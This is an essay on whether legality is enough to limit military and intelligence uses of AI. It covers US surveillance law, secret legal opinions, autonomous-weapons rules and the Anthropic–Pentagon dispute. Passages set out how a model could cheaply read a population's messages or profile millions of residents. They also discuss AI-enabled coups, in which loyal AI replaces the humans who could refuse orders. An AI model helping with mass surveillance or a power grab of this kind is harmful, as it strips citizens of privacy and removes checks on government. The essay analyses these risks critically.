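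The DIA requires only internal approval to search its database of US locations. It told Senator Ron Wyden's office in January 2021 that it had approved such searches five times in two and a half years. This suggests restraint, but the agency set the rule itself and could loosen it.

In a January 2022 report to the Director of National Intelligence, declassified in 2023, the government's own advisers acknowledged that it "would never have been permitted" to make billions of people carry tracking devices. Phones, connected cars and web tracking have had much the same effect. Yet according to ACLU and CDT, the advisers also listed arguments for why *Carpenter* might not cover purchases, including that the seller can consent to the sale and that intelligence work is a "special need" with looser rules.

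*Chatrie* weakens the argument about consent. Kagan rejected the idea that companies' data about phone users can be "freely passed on to the government". Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* suggests that courts will now ask whether a person meant to share data with a company or left it in the company's care. Under that test, most people whose weather app sells their location have a good claim to protection. But Kagan also wrote that police intrude on privacy "when they demand the information", and government lawyers can argue that a purchase is not a demand. Until a court rejects that argument, agencies can keep treating purchases of location data as lawful.

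### Surveillance aimed at foreigners

Americans' messages also reach intelligence agencies through programmes aimed at foreigners. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from US providers without a warrant for each target. If an American writes to a target, the agencies get those messages too, and the FBI can search the collected communications for a particular American without a warrant. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the programme's rules once a year but not the individual targets.

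Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, and Congress had not restored it by early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Collection has continued because the court approved another year of it in March. Providers must still hand over data while that approval lasts, according to McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the approval runs until 17 March 2027, and that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, has testified that the lapse caused no substantial decline in collection. A surveillance programme can therefore remain lawful for nine months after its statute expires.

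Executive Order 12333, a presidential order from 1981, governs much of the data collection abroad. No court approves the programmes run under it. Press reports cited by ACLU and CDT describe the National Security Agency (NSA) collecting nearly five billion phone location records a day, including Americans'. Much domestic data passes through foreign networks or is stored on servers abroad, so a programme can target foreigners and still collect a great deal about people in the United States.

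Under an "any lawful use" term, a model could analyse all this material. The law limits who may search Section 702 data and why, but most of those limits date from a time when searching took an analyst's effort. A model that reads every message in a database to look for connections could find Americans of interest whom no analyst would have thought to look up.

### When the executive interprets the law for itself

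Government lawyers have usually decided that a programme is lawful before a court rules on it. The most influential of them work in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding. The office keeps some of these opinions secret.

In August 2002 the US Justice Department advised that interrogation was torture only if it caused pain comparable to that of organ failure or death. A companion opinion approved waterboarding and other techniques for the CIA. The first opinion leaked in June 2004, and the department withdrew it that month after wide condemnation. But for almost two years, the government's official position was that these methods were lawful. A contractor that had promised to support every lawful use would have had little basis in its contract for refusing to help.

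The executive also stretched the law to collect phone records in bulk. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government demand business records "relevant" to an investigation. Officials interpreted this to include records of nearly every call in the United States, because some might be useful later. The surveillance court approved the programme from 2006, but it heard only the government's side and kept its orders secret. The public learned of the programme in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents.

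In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme. Congress ended bulk collection under Section 215 a few weeks later. Supporters of legality as a limit can fairly call this a success for the courts and elected legislators. But the correction took nine years and probably would not have happened without an illegal leak.

The boat strikes of 2025 show that the problem extends to lethal force. Starting that September, the US military attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the administration said were carrying drugs, killing more than 100 people by the end of the year. The administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which would allow it to treat smugglers as combatants. An Office of Legal Counsel opinion supported the strikes, and the administration kept it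 classified while they continued. The UN human rights chief and many legal scholars considered the strikes unlawful killings, since smuggling is a crime for which the Coast Guard normally arrests people.

If a supplier of AI for these strikes had agreed to "any lawful use", it could have objected only by disputing a legal opinion it had not read. Anthropic's two limits would not have helped either, as long as an officer approved each strike. This case supports the claim that legality is a weak limit, but it does not show that Anthropic's limits were strong enough.

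### Why courts may never review a programme

To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which means showing an actual or imminent injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they often spoke to people abroad whom the government might target. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that their fear of surveillance was too speculative. They could not prove that their conversations were being monitored because the government kept its list of targets secret.

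Even plaintiffs with better evidence can lose if the government invokes the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold information that would endanger national security. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, sued over the NSA's interception of internet traffic. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2021 because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets.

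Criminal defendants have a better chance of challenging the surveillance, since prosecutors must tell them when evidence comes from Section 702. But notice can take years. Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident arrested in 2011, learned that the government had used Section 702 in his case only in 2014, after he had pleaded guilty. In late 2024 a judge ruled that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching for his messages without a warrant, but she did not suppress the evidence. Investigators can also avoid such challenges through "parallel construction", in which they obtain the same evidence another way and conceal the original surveillance.

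The surveillance court can review secret programmes. On 17 March 2026 it objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' communications without the legally required approvals and records, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The court reportedly ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters but authorised another year of collection.

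The law required the administration to publish the ruling or a summary of it by 13 September. It had released neither by 26 October, when Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff complained in a letter. Meanwhile, the government was asking Congress to renew Section 702 and reporting that the FBI's searches for Americans were 98.9 percent compliant. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that agencies had not logged the filtered searches as searches, so audits would have missed them. If so, the compliance figure is a poor measure of the practice that worried the court.

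Secrecy does not rule out all review, since the court did find the problem. But it kept legislators and the public from judging how serious the problem was before deciding whether to keep the programme. An AI model could make such review harder, because someone has to decide whether each step in its analysis legally counts as a search.

### The Pentagon's own rule on autonomous weapons

No US statute bans fully autonomous weapons. The main rule specific to them is DoD Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

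The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A 2018 US government paper describes "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander could satisfy the directive by deciding where and when to release a drone that then chooses its own targets. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would prohibit using Claude to select those targets, so the ban and the directive differ on the most disputed kind of weapon.

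The directive requires developers to test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and to test them again if machine learning changes how they operate. Senior officials have to approve most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for an "urgent military need", and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

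Congress requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, and to notify Congress of waivers. These laws help legislators respond to a looser rule, but they do not prevent the Pentagon from adopting one. The law of war, including its ban on deliberately attacking civilians, still applies to every weapon, but it does not set a minimum for human control or model reliability.

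### Profiling millions of residents

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency buys a year of location and browsing data on five million US residents and has a model build a profile of each one. If an analyst needed an hour per person, the job would take 2,500 analysts a year, but a small staff could do it with a model.

Before the agency bought the data, its lawyers would check the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts how the government can obtain records from phone companies and other communications providers, but not from data brokers. FISA regulates several kinds of surveillance but does not explicitly cover purchases, and the Pentagon maintains that purchases fall outside it. The Fourth Amendment is the most serious obstacle, especially for location data after *Chatrie*. The lawyers could still advise that a purchase is not a search, since the Supreme Court has not ruled otherwise.

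The purchase would also have to follow the Pentagon's manual on intelligence activities, which treats information as publicly available if anyone can buy it. The manual lets the agency intentionally collect such information about US persons when it reasonably believes this is necessary for one of its functions. A senior official has to consider the volume and sensitivity of a large collection, but that official belongs to the agency that wants the data.

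Brokers often sell location data without names, but a phone that spends every night at one address usually belongs to someone who lives there. The model could match phones to addresses, then to public records and social media accounts. The ACLU and CDT warn that AI can do this faster than any human and at scale. No federal statute specifically requires a warrant for this kind of analysis once an agency lawfully holds the data. The rules on searching Section 702 material do not apply to data from a broker.

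The Privacy Act of 1974 might stop part of the project. It covers records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or other identifier, so it would almost certainly cover the finished profiles. The agency would have to publish a notice describing the system. The Act would also generally forbid the agency to record how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, so a profile that listed someone's mosque and the rallies they attended could be illegal.

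But the Act has an exception for authorised law enforcement activity, which some courts have interpreted broadly. The agency could also leave out religion and politics but keep the raw locations, from which a model could infer both again whenever an official asked. The Act would not protect people on student or work visas.

The law becomes much stricter when officials act on the profiles. It bars them from prosecuting people for their opinions or singling them out because of their religion. A defendant could challenge the evidence if prosecutors disclosed where it came from. But most of the five million people would never be charged or learn that they had a profile, and they would struggle to prove standing to sue.

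Under an "any lawful use" term, the agency could therefore probably buy the data and build at least a basic profile of every person, relying on its own lawyers' view of the Fourth Amendment. Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance would prohibit the project. OpenAI's amended contract appears to prohibit it too, at least for US persons.

### What a developer's limit can add

Defenders of the Pentagon's position can reply that the worst abuses are already crimes or constitutional violations. Officials may not wiretap a political opponent without a court order or use the army to arrest critics, and defenders can argue that a government willing to break those laws would hardly respect a usage policy. This reply is persuasive when officials know they are acting illegally, but less so in the cases above, where officials had a legal argument that government lawyers had approved.

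A developer is also no better placed than the government to interpret the law. Its lawyers know fewer of the facts, answer to shareholders and have no public authority. But a developer does not need to interpret the law to write a usage restriction that forbids a specific activity. Anthropic could object to mass surveillance without deciding whether *Chatrie* covers purchases.

A company that sets its own terms would still have to interpret them. The ACLU and CDT point to a New York Times report that Anthropic had not objected to the use of its models on information collected under FISA, which may include Section 702 material. Civil liberties groups consider the warrantless search of that material for Americans' messages one of the main forms of domestic surveillance. If the report is right, Anthropic set a limit that many of its supporters would dispute, and did so without any public debate.

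Contracts can also be as secret as legal opinions, and harder to enforce than statutes. The Pentagon could have used Claude Gov for the profiling project without Anthropic finding out. But the ban would still have given people inside the government a clear rule to cite. If an analyst's superiors say that a secret opinion permits the project, the analyst may be unable to judge whether they are right, but can easily see that profiling five million residents breaks a ban on mass domestic surveillance.

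## Why domestic uses matter most for the concentration of power

AI used against a state's own population is more worrying than AI used against a foreign army, mainly because it can replace the people whose cooperation a government needs to control its citizens. Profiling five million residents by hand takes 2,500 people, any of whom could refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. With a model, the agency no longer needs most of them, so fewer people are in a position to object.

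### Why rulers need cooperation

Rulers need other people to watch, police and fight for them. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 and even more informants, in a country of some 16 million people.

People in such jobs can refuse orders, though they rarely mutiny and more often work slowly, look away or leak information. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers avoided using force, and within hours enough members had got inside to vote the decree down. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the vote partly to the passive conduct of soldiers and police. Rulers also avoid giving orders that their forces might not follow, so the possibility of refusal restrains them even when no one refuses.

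*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and would then no longer need to win supporters for a coup. The paper is mainly about systems more capable than today's. Amodei applies similar reasoning to existing autocracies in *The Adolescence of Technology*. These governments need people to carry out their orders, and are limited by how inhumane those people are willing to be. He fears that a handful of people could one day operate a drone army without anyone else's help. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he adds that professionally trained humans are more likely than such an army to object to illegal orders.

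A foreign army has its own soldiers, weapons and government, and can fight back. Using AI against it also leaves the attacking country's citizens about as well protected from their own government as before, because that government still needs police and officials at home. If the government uses AI to watch or police its citizens, it needs fewer of the people who might have refused its orders.

How much this matters today depends on the task. Language models can already read and sort records about people, but they cannot make arrests. Better information still reduces the number of officers a government needs. Breaking up a march of 100,000 people takes thousands of police, while detaining its 200 organisers the night before might take a few hundred.

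Amodei proposes that democracies use AI for national defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home entirely illegitimate. He finds autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy harder to judge because democracies may need both to defend themselves. This position suits his company, Anthropic, which sells to the Pentagon. That is a reason to test the position carefully, but it doesn't make it wrong. Unlike Amodei's proposal, the two limits that Anthropic kept in its talks with the Pentagon did not cover propaganda.

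### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI helps a government control its population comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition reduces protest. They combined news records of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. About 28,000 of the contracts were between facial-recognition companies and police or other security agencies.

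Local governments bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), security agencies there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter.

It is hard to measure whether the technology works because places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison could suggest that AI causes protest. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues first identified the local weather conditions that tended to go with unrest, especially on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. They then checked whether the same kind of weather led to less unrest in prefectures whose security agencies had already bought more AI.

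An increase of one standard deviation in AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by half or more. Cameras without AI made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies such as hospitals and schools. This last finding makes it less likely that the results arose simply because well-run or technically advanced prefectures have fewer protests.

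The researchers also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This finding is the most relevant to the argument about cooperation, because it suggests that software took over some of the work of officers on the street. But it doesn't show that the officers who were no longer needed would have refused an order.

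The study has other limitations. Although the weather is random, AI purchases are not, so a prefecture that bought more AI may also have become more repressive in ways the researchers could not measure. The estimate for AI without cameras is statistically weak, and with some sets of controls it is significant only at the 10 percent level. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Facial recognition also has narrower uses than a language model, and American police face courts and a press that Chinese police do not. The study is good evidence that this kind of AI can suppress protest where the state is free to use it, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a democracy.

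Companies that supplied AI for repression also benefited. In the two years after its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Some of these additional products were for commercial customers. Such companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys AI to control its own people can therefore end up with a stronger AI industry and sell the same tools to other governments.

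### What it would cost to read everyone's messages

The police mostly use facial recognition to find out who was where. They could also use language models to find out what people think, which now costs far less than it used to.

Suppose 300 million people each send 50 messages a day, and a message averages 50 tokens (the pieces of text that models process), or a little under 40 English words. That makes 15 billion messages and 750 billion tokens a day. In 2025, developers charged roughly $0.10 per million tokens for text fed into their smallest models. At that price, a model could read all the messages for $75,000 a day.

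At ten seconds a message, people would need about 42 million hours a day to do the same reading. That is about 5.2 million eight-hour shifts, four times the roughly 1.3 million people on active duty in the US military.

| Who reads the messages | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, $0.10 per million tokens | $75,000 | $27 million |
| More capable model, $5 per million tokens | $3.75 million | $1.4 billion |
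| People, $25 an hour | $1 billion | $380 billion |

These figures cover only reading. Having the small model also give each message a five-token score, at four times the price per token, would add $30,000 a day. Processing its instructions would add more, depending on how many messages it read at once. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, the small model would still cost less than $300 million a year. The number of people matters more than the money, because a government that could afford five million readers would still have to trust all of them.

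The calculation assumes that the government already has the messages, and getting them is the harder part. Many messaging apps use end-to-end encryption, so even the company that carries a message cannot read it. To get other messages, an agency would have to break into the companies' systems or compel or persuade the companies to hand them over, and their lawyers and engineers could object. The government would therefore still need cooperation, but from different people. Amodei predicts that sufficiently powerful AI could break into almost any computer system, which would remove this obstacle too. His other example requires no hacking. A government could record conversations in public places, which he thinks would probably be constitutional, and have AI transcribe and interpret them all.

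False alarms are the other problem. Suppose a model looks for people planning political violence and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent. In a population of 300 million, that is about 3 million people. If there were 3,000 real plotters and the model caught every one, only about one in a thousand flagged people would be a real plotter. Spending an hour on each case would take 375,000 eight-hour shifts, so the agency would again need a large staff. A better model could recheck the flagged cases and reduce their number, although it might repeat some of the first model's mistakes.

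But accuracy matters much less to a government that wants to frighten people. It could deny every flagged person a passport or a public job without checking whether the flags were correct. Dissent is also easier to find than a plot, because many people express it openly. Amodei imagines a list of everyone who disagrees with the government on some issue, including people who never say so directly. Such a list could contain hundreds of thousands of errors and still deter people from criticising the government. So false alarms protect the public mainly when the state has to justify its decisions to a court.

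### When foreign tools come home

A limit on domestic uses requires someone to say which uses are domestic, and three kinds of case make this difficult.

It makes more sense to base a limit on whom the analysis is about than on where the data came from. Foreign intelligence programmes collect a great deal of data about citizens, and under a limit based on the data's source, an agency could search all of it for critics at home. An agency that uses a model to follow a foreign spy's messages and finds an American contact is still investigating the spy, but if it searches the same database for every American who opposes a war, it is watching its own population. A test based on whom the analysis is about also fits the argument about cooperation better, but it is hard to enforce because both searches can use the same model, database and staff.

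Governments also use armies at home. In June 2025 President Trump sent about 4,000 National Guard troops and 700 Marines to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids, over the objections of California's governor. A federal judge ruled in September that the administration had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by using the troops for police work, and the government appealed. Trump also sent troops to other cities, including Washington and Memphis.

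A model that plans patrols and supplies for a unit overseas can do the same for one in Los Angeles. Neither of Anthropic's two limits would forbid this, as long as the model did not monitor residents on a large scale or select targets for weapons. The danger grows when AI replaces soldiers, but using it only for logistics leaves most of the check on power in place, because the deployment still takes thousands of soldiers who can refuse an unlawful order.

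Weapons are the hardest case. The Pentagon has passed surplus equipment, including armoured vehicles, to local police since the 1990s. In May 2020 the US border agency flew an unarmed Predator, a type of drone used in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, over protests in Minneapolis. Amodei would allow fully autonomous weapons against foreign adversaries such as an invading Russia but ban them at home, for the police as well as the military. But a government planning to seize power would not respect the ban, and it would already own the weapons.

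He partly anticipates this. He wants courts, legislatures and senior human overseers to have authority over autonomous weapons, either because a legal panel controls an "off switch" or because developers train the systems to seek out legitimate oversight. Either safeguard would have to be in place before the army receives the weapons and survive attempts to remove it. The state can apply the distinction between foreign and domestic to each use of surveillance as it happens, but for weapons it has to apply that distinction when deciding what to build. There is therefore a good case for restricting fully autonomous weapons even when their stated purpose is foreign.

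### The 2025 dispute over law enforcement

Anthropic had already refused domestic uses before its conflict with the Pentagon became public. In *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*, Albergotti (2025) reported for the news outlet Semafor that the company had recently turned down requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement agencies. The contractors wanted exceptions to its usage policy for tasks including surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic also limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could use Claude, because all three conduct surveillance.

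His account relies on two senior officials who spoke anonymously, and Anthropic declined to comment. The officials suspected the company of enforcing its rules selectively for political reasons. They also complained that its terms were vague enough to allow broad interpretation, and one thought the policy amounted to a moral judgement about how the agencies do their work. The refusals caused practical problems for some contractors because, according to the officials, Claude was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top secret work.

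The charge of selective enforcement is hard to assess because, in the published account, the officials did not identify an agency that Anthropic had treated more generously under the same rule. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, since Albergotti notes that the policy did not define "domestic surveillance" in a law enforcement context. OpenAI, by comparison, prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which suggests that it accepted monitoring with legal authority.

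Anthropic's rule was also broader than the argument about cooperation can justify. As quoted by Gizmodo, it barred customers from using Claude to track a person's location, emotional state or communications "without their consent". Taken literally, this would stop the FBI from using Claude to follow a suspected kidnapper under a warrant. Because such an investigation concerns one person and needs a judge's approval, it gives the government very little power over everyone else.

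The three agencies also raise different concerns. The Secret Service investigates threats against the president and other officials, so it usually looks at particular people. ICE enforces immigration law against a population of millions, so a tool that finds one person for it can soon be used to search for all of them. The FBI does both kinds of work. A rule that covers surveillance in general doesn't distinguish these uses by how many people are watched or whether they are suspected of anything. The limit on mass surveillance that Anthropic later defended against the Pentagon fits the argument about concentration of power more closely than a general rule does.

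Albergotti compares Claude with ordinary office software such as Microsoft Office, which an agency can buy without worrying about whether it uses Excel to count weapons or pencils. The comparison fairly describes what government buyers expect. But an agency that keeps a watch list in Excel still needs people to read the files and decide who goes on the list, and a language model can do much of that work.

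### Objections to putting domestic uses first

Foreign uses can also concentrate power. Amodei warns that a country far ahead in AI could dominate all the others, and that this could end in a global dictatorship. A foreign army is a check only if it has some chance of resisting, and it may have none against a much more advanced opponent. Occupying powers have always needed soldiers to control the people they conquer. If AI does that work, those people lose the same protection that citizens lose at home. War can also strengthen a leader at home through emergency powers and secrecy. The distinction between foreign and domestic uses is therefore most useful when the countries involved are fairly evenly matched.

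Another objection is that foreigners matter too. A person in Pakistan whose messages an American model analyses cannot vote in US elections and has little chance of suing in a US court. Someone who cares about privacy or wrongful death has no reason to care less about victims abroad. The case for putting domestic uses first concerns only the risk that a government escapes the control of the people it governs. Surveillance of Pakistanis does less to free the US government from voters' control than surveillance of Americans would. A developer might therefore start with a limit on domestic surveillance, but the argument doesn't show that unlimited surveillance abroad is acceptable. It also gives no reason to leave out immigrants and foreign students inside the country, since they live under the same police as citizens and a system built to watch them can also be used to watch citizens.

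Police also have good reasons to use AI. A model could search seized files for evidence of child abuse, link a series of frauds or find a missing person. Banning every domestic use would give up these benefits and do little to prevent a dictatorship. This is a strong objection to the broad rule of 2025, but a much weaker one to a limit on surveillance without individual suspicion, because most ordinary investigations begin with a crime or a suspect.

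Finally, human forces have often obeyed terrible orders. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership replaced and later imprisoned him, and the army cleared the city in early June, killing at least hundreds of people. If soldiers will usually shoot when ordered to, AI removes less protection than the argument suggests.

History gives little reason to count on people refusing a ruler's orders, but the possibility of refusal can be a valuable check even if it often fails. Rulers cannot be sure in advance which units will obey, and Yoon's attempt to impose martial law collapsed partly because some soldiers hesitated for a few hours. Even obedient forces limit what a ruler can do, because there are only so many of them. The Stasi's officers were mostly loyal, but there were too few to read every letter and listen to every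 call in East Germany.

An AI system does not have to be more obedient than a soldier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers build systems that follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. If this worked, millions of copies of a model could refuse the same unlawful order, which no army has ever done. But because the copies share the same training, they could also all obey it. A ruler who can retrain the model has to change it only once, instead of winning over a great many people separately.

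## The argument that private suppliers should not veto lawful state uses

Anthropic's critics rarely argue that mass domestic surveillance is a good idea. They argue that a company has no right to settle the question for an elected government, even if the company's answer is the right one. At its strongest, the argument has four steps:

1. Decisions about force and intelligence belong to officials who answer to voters.
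2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use of its product takes over part of such a decision.
3. The supplier's executives do not answer to voters.
4. Restrictions of this kind are therefore illegitimate.

Some people who make this argument care most about civilian control of the military, others about soldiers who depend on a tool that might fail them, and others about a few companies setting public policy. A reply that addresses one of these concerns may not address the others.

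### Civilian control, reliability and private power

The constitutional objection concerns who commands the armed forces. Trump wrote on 27 February that how the military fights is a decision for "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF", and Hegseth, posting the same day, ruled out any role for "unelected tech executives". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced both posts in full. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, its chief legal affairs officer, O'Neill (2026), argued that a company cannot sell itself as indispensable to national defence and then decide when the country may use its product. She said operational control "can't rest with a private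 permission structure".

Palmer Luckey made a more specific case in a post that Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes at length. Luckey founded Anduril, which sells autonomous weapons to the Pentagon, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome. He points out that simple-sounding limits require difficult judgements. If a contract allows autonomous systems only for defence, someone has to decide whether a carrier group off a hostile coast is defensive, or whether protecting a ship during an attack counts as defence. He argues that a supplier with a say in those answers shares in decisions that voters gave to elected officials.

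The practical objection to a supplier veto would apply even in a country without elections. Commanders plan around their tools, and people may die if a tool fails during an operation. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Thayer (2026) made the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing that a vendor able to withhold, alter or put conditions on access can create a risk "even without an intent to sabotage".

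The Pentagon's main example was the raid that captured Maduro. *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) cites an official who said Anthropic had raised Claude's role in a way that implied it might disapprove, because "people were shot". According to a Semafor report quoted by Stratechery, a Palantir executive had formed this impression during a regular check-in with Anthropic and passed it on to the Pentagon. Anthropic denied this account, saying it had not discussed any specific operation with the Pentagon and had discussed only technical matters with its partners. One executive's impression of a conversation, relayed by an official, is poor proof that Anthropic would have obstructed anything, though a commander who heard it might sensibly have asked for a backup.

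Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argues that a private company that keeps the final say over the use of sufficiently powerful AI is building a rival centre of power. He draws on Amodei's January 2026 comparison of selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson reasons that if a private company had invented nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy it. He accepts that today's models are nowhere near that powerful, but Anthropic expects them to become so. He concludes that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will either destroy the company or remove Amodei. He adds that he does not want Anthropic destroyed.

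In November a Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's warnings about AI for a similar purpose when it urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, Foretek reports.

### Whether officials answer to voters

Voters can hold officials responsible only for actions they know about. Two presidential elections passed before the public learned of the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Thompson himself recalls how creatively the NSA interpreted the law in those years, and writes that one might have hoped the telecom companies would take a stand as Anthropic did. Qwest, a regional phone company, apparently did. A lawyer for its former chief executive said in 2006 that the company had refused to give the government its customers' call records because it doubted that the request was legal. Thompson's sympathy for such a refusal is hard to reconcile with his conclusion, because phone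 company executives are also unelected.

Accountability also breaks down when the state uses a tool against voters. If a government finds and frightens its critics, they are less likely to organise, publish or stand for office, so the government is less likely to lose the next election. Anyone who believes that officials should answer to voters has a reason to want obstacles to such programmes, whoever imposes them.

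Voters also elect Congress, which the Constitution gives the power to declare war, fund the armed forces and make rules for them. Even America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* describes the terms of war as a job for the federal government, "including Congress". The Pentagon demanded that suppliers accept "any lawful use", but no statute required them to. Hegseth had far more democratic authority than Amodei because he answers to an elected president, but Anthropic was refusing an official's contract terms, not defying a law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, objects to leaving such rules to bargaining between the two sides. An expert comment from the University of Oxford similarly describes usage policies as companies' attempt to impose limits where clear institutional frameworks are missing.

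Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who has spent years calling for more government oversight of AI, offers a different reply. He cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which almost twice as many respondents supported letting AI companies limit what the military does with their products as supported unrestricted military use. This is weak evidence for a supplier's authority, because a poll is not a mandate and respondents may have had very different restrictions in mind. But it does make it harder to present the Pentagon's demand as the will of the people.

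### Refusing and commanding

A supplier that refuses a use leaves the army free to act by every other means, whereas a supplier in command could make the army do something. This difference counts against the second premise, which equates a restriction with a share in the decision. Anthropic's lawyer relied on it in the D.C. Circuit, arguing that the government can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, Bloomberg Government reports. In February Hegseth boasted of having many other vendors, and OpenAI signed a contract on the day of his deadline. Anthropic's refusal meant that the Pentagon lost a product it liked and needed several months of work to replace it, but no one has publicly identified an operation that the refusal prevented.

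Wiblin thinks Luckey uses "democracy" to mean both that elected leaders control the army and that private people must work on whatever those leaders choose. Wiblin accepts the first meaning and associates the second with countries like China and North Korea. This distinction answers Luckey if the government punishes a company for refusing, as Lin found it had. It is a weaker reply when the government merely insists on its terms and takes its business elsewhere, which Wiblin thinks could be reasonable.

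AFPI has a better answer. Thayer agrees that a company may turn down the government's business, but he thinks it may not become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The distinction makes sense, because an army can plan around a company that never sold it anything, but has no good options when a company adds conditions after the army has come to depend on its product. But both of Anthropic's bans were in its terms from the beginning, the companies that brought Claude onto classified networks had agreed to them, and it was the Pentagon that asked for a change.

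The strength of Luckey's objection about definitions also depends on who applies them. On classified networks, the Pentagon decided whether a use of Claude Gov was "mass surveillance", because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using it. Anthropic would have had a say only if a dispute had later come to light. OpenAI says it runs its own classifiers on the Pentagon's traffic. If so, OpenAI has to decide every day what counts as a forbidden use, and Luckey's objection applies more strongly to the OpenAI contract the Pentagon signed than to the Anthropic contract it rejected.

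Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary could even welcome such terms in a contract, because he might trust himself but not every successor. A successor could unilaterally cancel a department directive with the same restrictions, but would need the supplier's agreement to change a contract.

### What other suppliers forbid

Critics often say that no other defence supplier behaves like Anthropic. Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* criticises the Pentagon but calls its principle "entirely defensible", because Raytheon does not choose the targets for its missiles and Lockheed Martin does not choose the missions for its planes. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) adds that radar, jet engines and GPS also came without a corporate veto.

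These comparisons are accurate but favour the Pentagon. GPS was the Pentagon's own programme, and Lockheed builds fighters to military specifications with public money. CEPA's *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance* observes that the Pentagon used to build its critical technologies itself or tightly control their production, whereas private firms with customers worldwide now develop the leading AI models. Claude is more like commercial software that the Pentagon buys than a missile it commissioned.

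Commercial products do come with their makers' terms. Four trade associations explain in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that Congress has for more than thirty years told agencies to buy commercial technology where practicable. Agencies have traditionally used the seller's ordinary terms and added only the clauses that the law requires or commercial practice allows. The associations represent many companies that sell to the Pentagon this way and want to keep doing so, but their general defence of commercial terms does not show that a ban on a lawful military use is an ordinary term.

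Most suppliers' limits have other purposes. Sun Microsystems' licence for Java, a widely used programming language, stated that the software was not designed or intended for running nuclear facilities. The terms for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, include a similar statement about weapons. These statements mainly protect the maker from blame if something goes wrong. Software licences also commonly cap the number of users, which protects the maker's income.

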